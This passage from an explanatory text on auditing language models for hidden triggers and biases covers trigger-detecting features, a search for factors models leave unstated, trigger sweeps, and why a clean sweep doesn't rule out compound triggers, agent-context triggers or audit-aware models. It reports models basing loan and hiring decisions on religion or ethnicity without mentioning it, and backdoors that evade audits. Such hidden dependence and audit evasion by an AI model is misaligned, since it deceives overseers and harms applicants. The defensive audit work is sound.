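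In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) split the same model's activations into thousands of features and found some that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. They chose those features by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary ones, which is possible only when the trigger is known. Many of the features that best detected the trigger also had little effect on the behavior when the researchers switched them off. The activation of such a feature is therefore good evidence that the trigger is present, but not that the feature causes the behavior.

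### Factors missing from the model's reasoning

In many audits, nobody has planted a trigger, and the concern is that a model's decisions depend on something it doesn't mention. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for such factors using only prompts and replies. The program shows another language model 30 sample inputs, such as job applications, and asks it to suggest factors that might affect the decision. The program then creates two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and compares the audited model's decisions.

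Only applications where the decision changes count as evidence. If b applications succeed only with the factor and c succeed only without it, the test statistic is approximately

(b − c) / √(b + c)

which should rarely exceed 2 in either direction if the factor makes no difference. The program demands stronger evidence when it tests more factors, and it starts with small samples so that it can drop unpromising factors early. It also discards any factor that the model cites as a reason in more than 30 percent of the cases where its decision changed.

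Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and mentioned religion in only 12.4 percent of the changed decisions. With 2,500 applications, this gap could arise if 224 were approved only with the minority religion and 131 only without it, which gives a statistic of 4.9. In hiring, QwQ-32B favored applicants who spoke Spanish by 4.0 points. Several models favored women or applicants with names common among Black Americans, usually by about 3 points. The 95 percent confidence intervals for about a third of the flagged factors include zero, so the evidence is uneven.

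This search can find any factor that a language model would suggest after reading the inputs. It would miss an arbitrary password, which nobody would suggest, or a condition that the sample inputs give no hint of.

### From a clue to a sweep

Discovery methods return a phrase, a subject or a factor. To learn where behavior changes and how sharply, the auditor has to turn that clue into a running variable.

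This is easiest when the clue contains a number. The scanner found "Current year: 2024", but the auditor still doesn't know whether the model misbehaves only in 2024 or in every later year too. The auditor can find out by varying the stated year, which takes a few hundred requests. If the model misbehaves from 2024 onward, the auditor can switch to full dates and use bisection to check whether the change comes exactly on January 1.

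Other clues need a scale. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the auditor could write messages that range from mild interest to obsession, have several people rate them, and measure how often the Voldemort quotation appears at each rating. Because the ratings only approximate what the model responds to, a sharp threshold may look like a gradual slope. For a phrase, the auditor can use the number of trigger tokens in the prompt as the running variable, as in the tests of partial triggers by Bullwinkel and colleagues. The resulting curve shows how closely the prompt has to match the trigger.

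A sweep can also explain a small average effect. Arcuschin and colleagues found that some models respond to how formally an applicant writes. Suppose formal letters raise the interview rate by 4 points on average. The rate might rise slightly with each step in formality, or jump by 40 points at one level that only a tenth of the applicants cross. Rewriting each letter at nine levels of formality would show which pattern holds.

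As after any search, the auditor should use new prompts for the sweep.

### What a clean sweep rules out

Suppose the auditor of the coding assistant sends 200 tasks for each year from 2015 to 2035 and finds security flaws in about 10 percent of the programs in every year. After allowing for 20 comparisons between neighboring years, a sweep of this size has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 14-point jump. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that there is no much larger jump for such tasks when the prompt gives the year in that form.

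The assistant might still respond to "the date is May 3, 2024", to recent headlines or to a second condition that the prompts never met. One of the backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues trained works only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. A sweep along any other variable would show nothing unless the prompts happened to include both. With 100 possible conditions, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three to test.

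The trigger may also lie outside the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists web pages, emails, the set of tools available to the model and earlier events in a conversation as possible triggers. Testing a model in a chat window therefore doesn't establish how it will behave as part of a different system. A model that can distinguish an audit from ordinary use may also not show the behavior during the audit.

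Inspecting the weights does not remove all of these limits. Khilar reports that cryptographers have proved an attacker can give some kinds of neural network a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. Those proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they don't cover the models in these experiments, which learned their backdoors from examples.

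A sweep that finds nothing should reassure an auditor more if it would have caught more of the plausible triggers. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant has a hidden trigger. If the sweep would catch 80 percent of the plausible triggers, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If the sweep would catch only 5 percent of them, because most have nothing to do with dates, the chance falls only to 9.5 percent.
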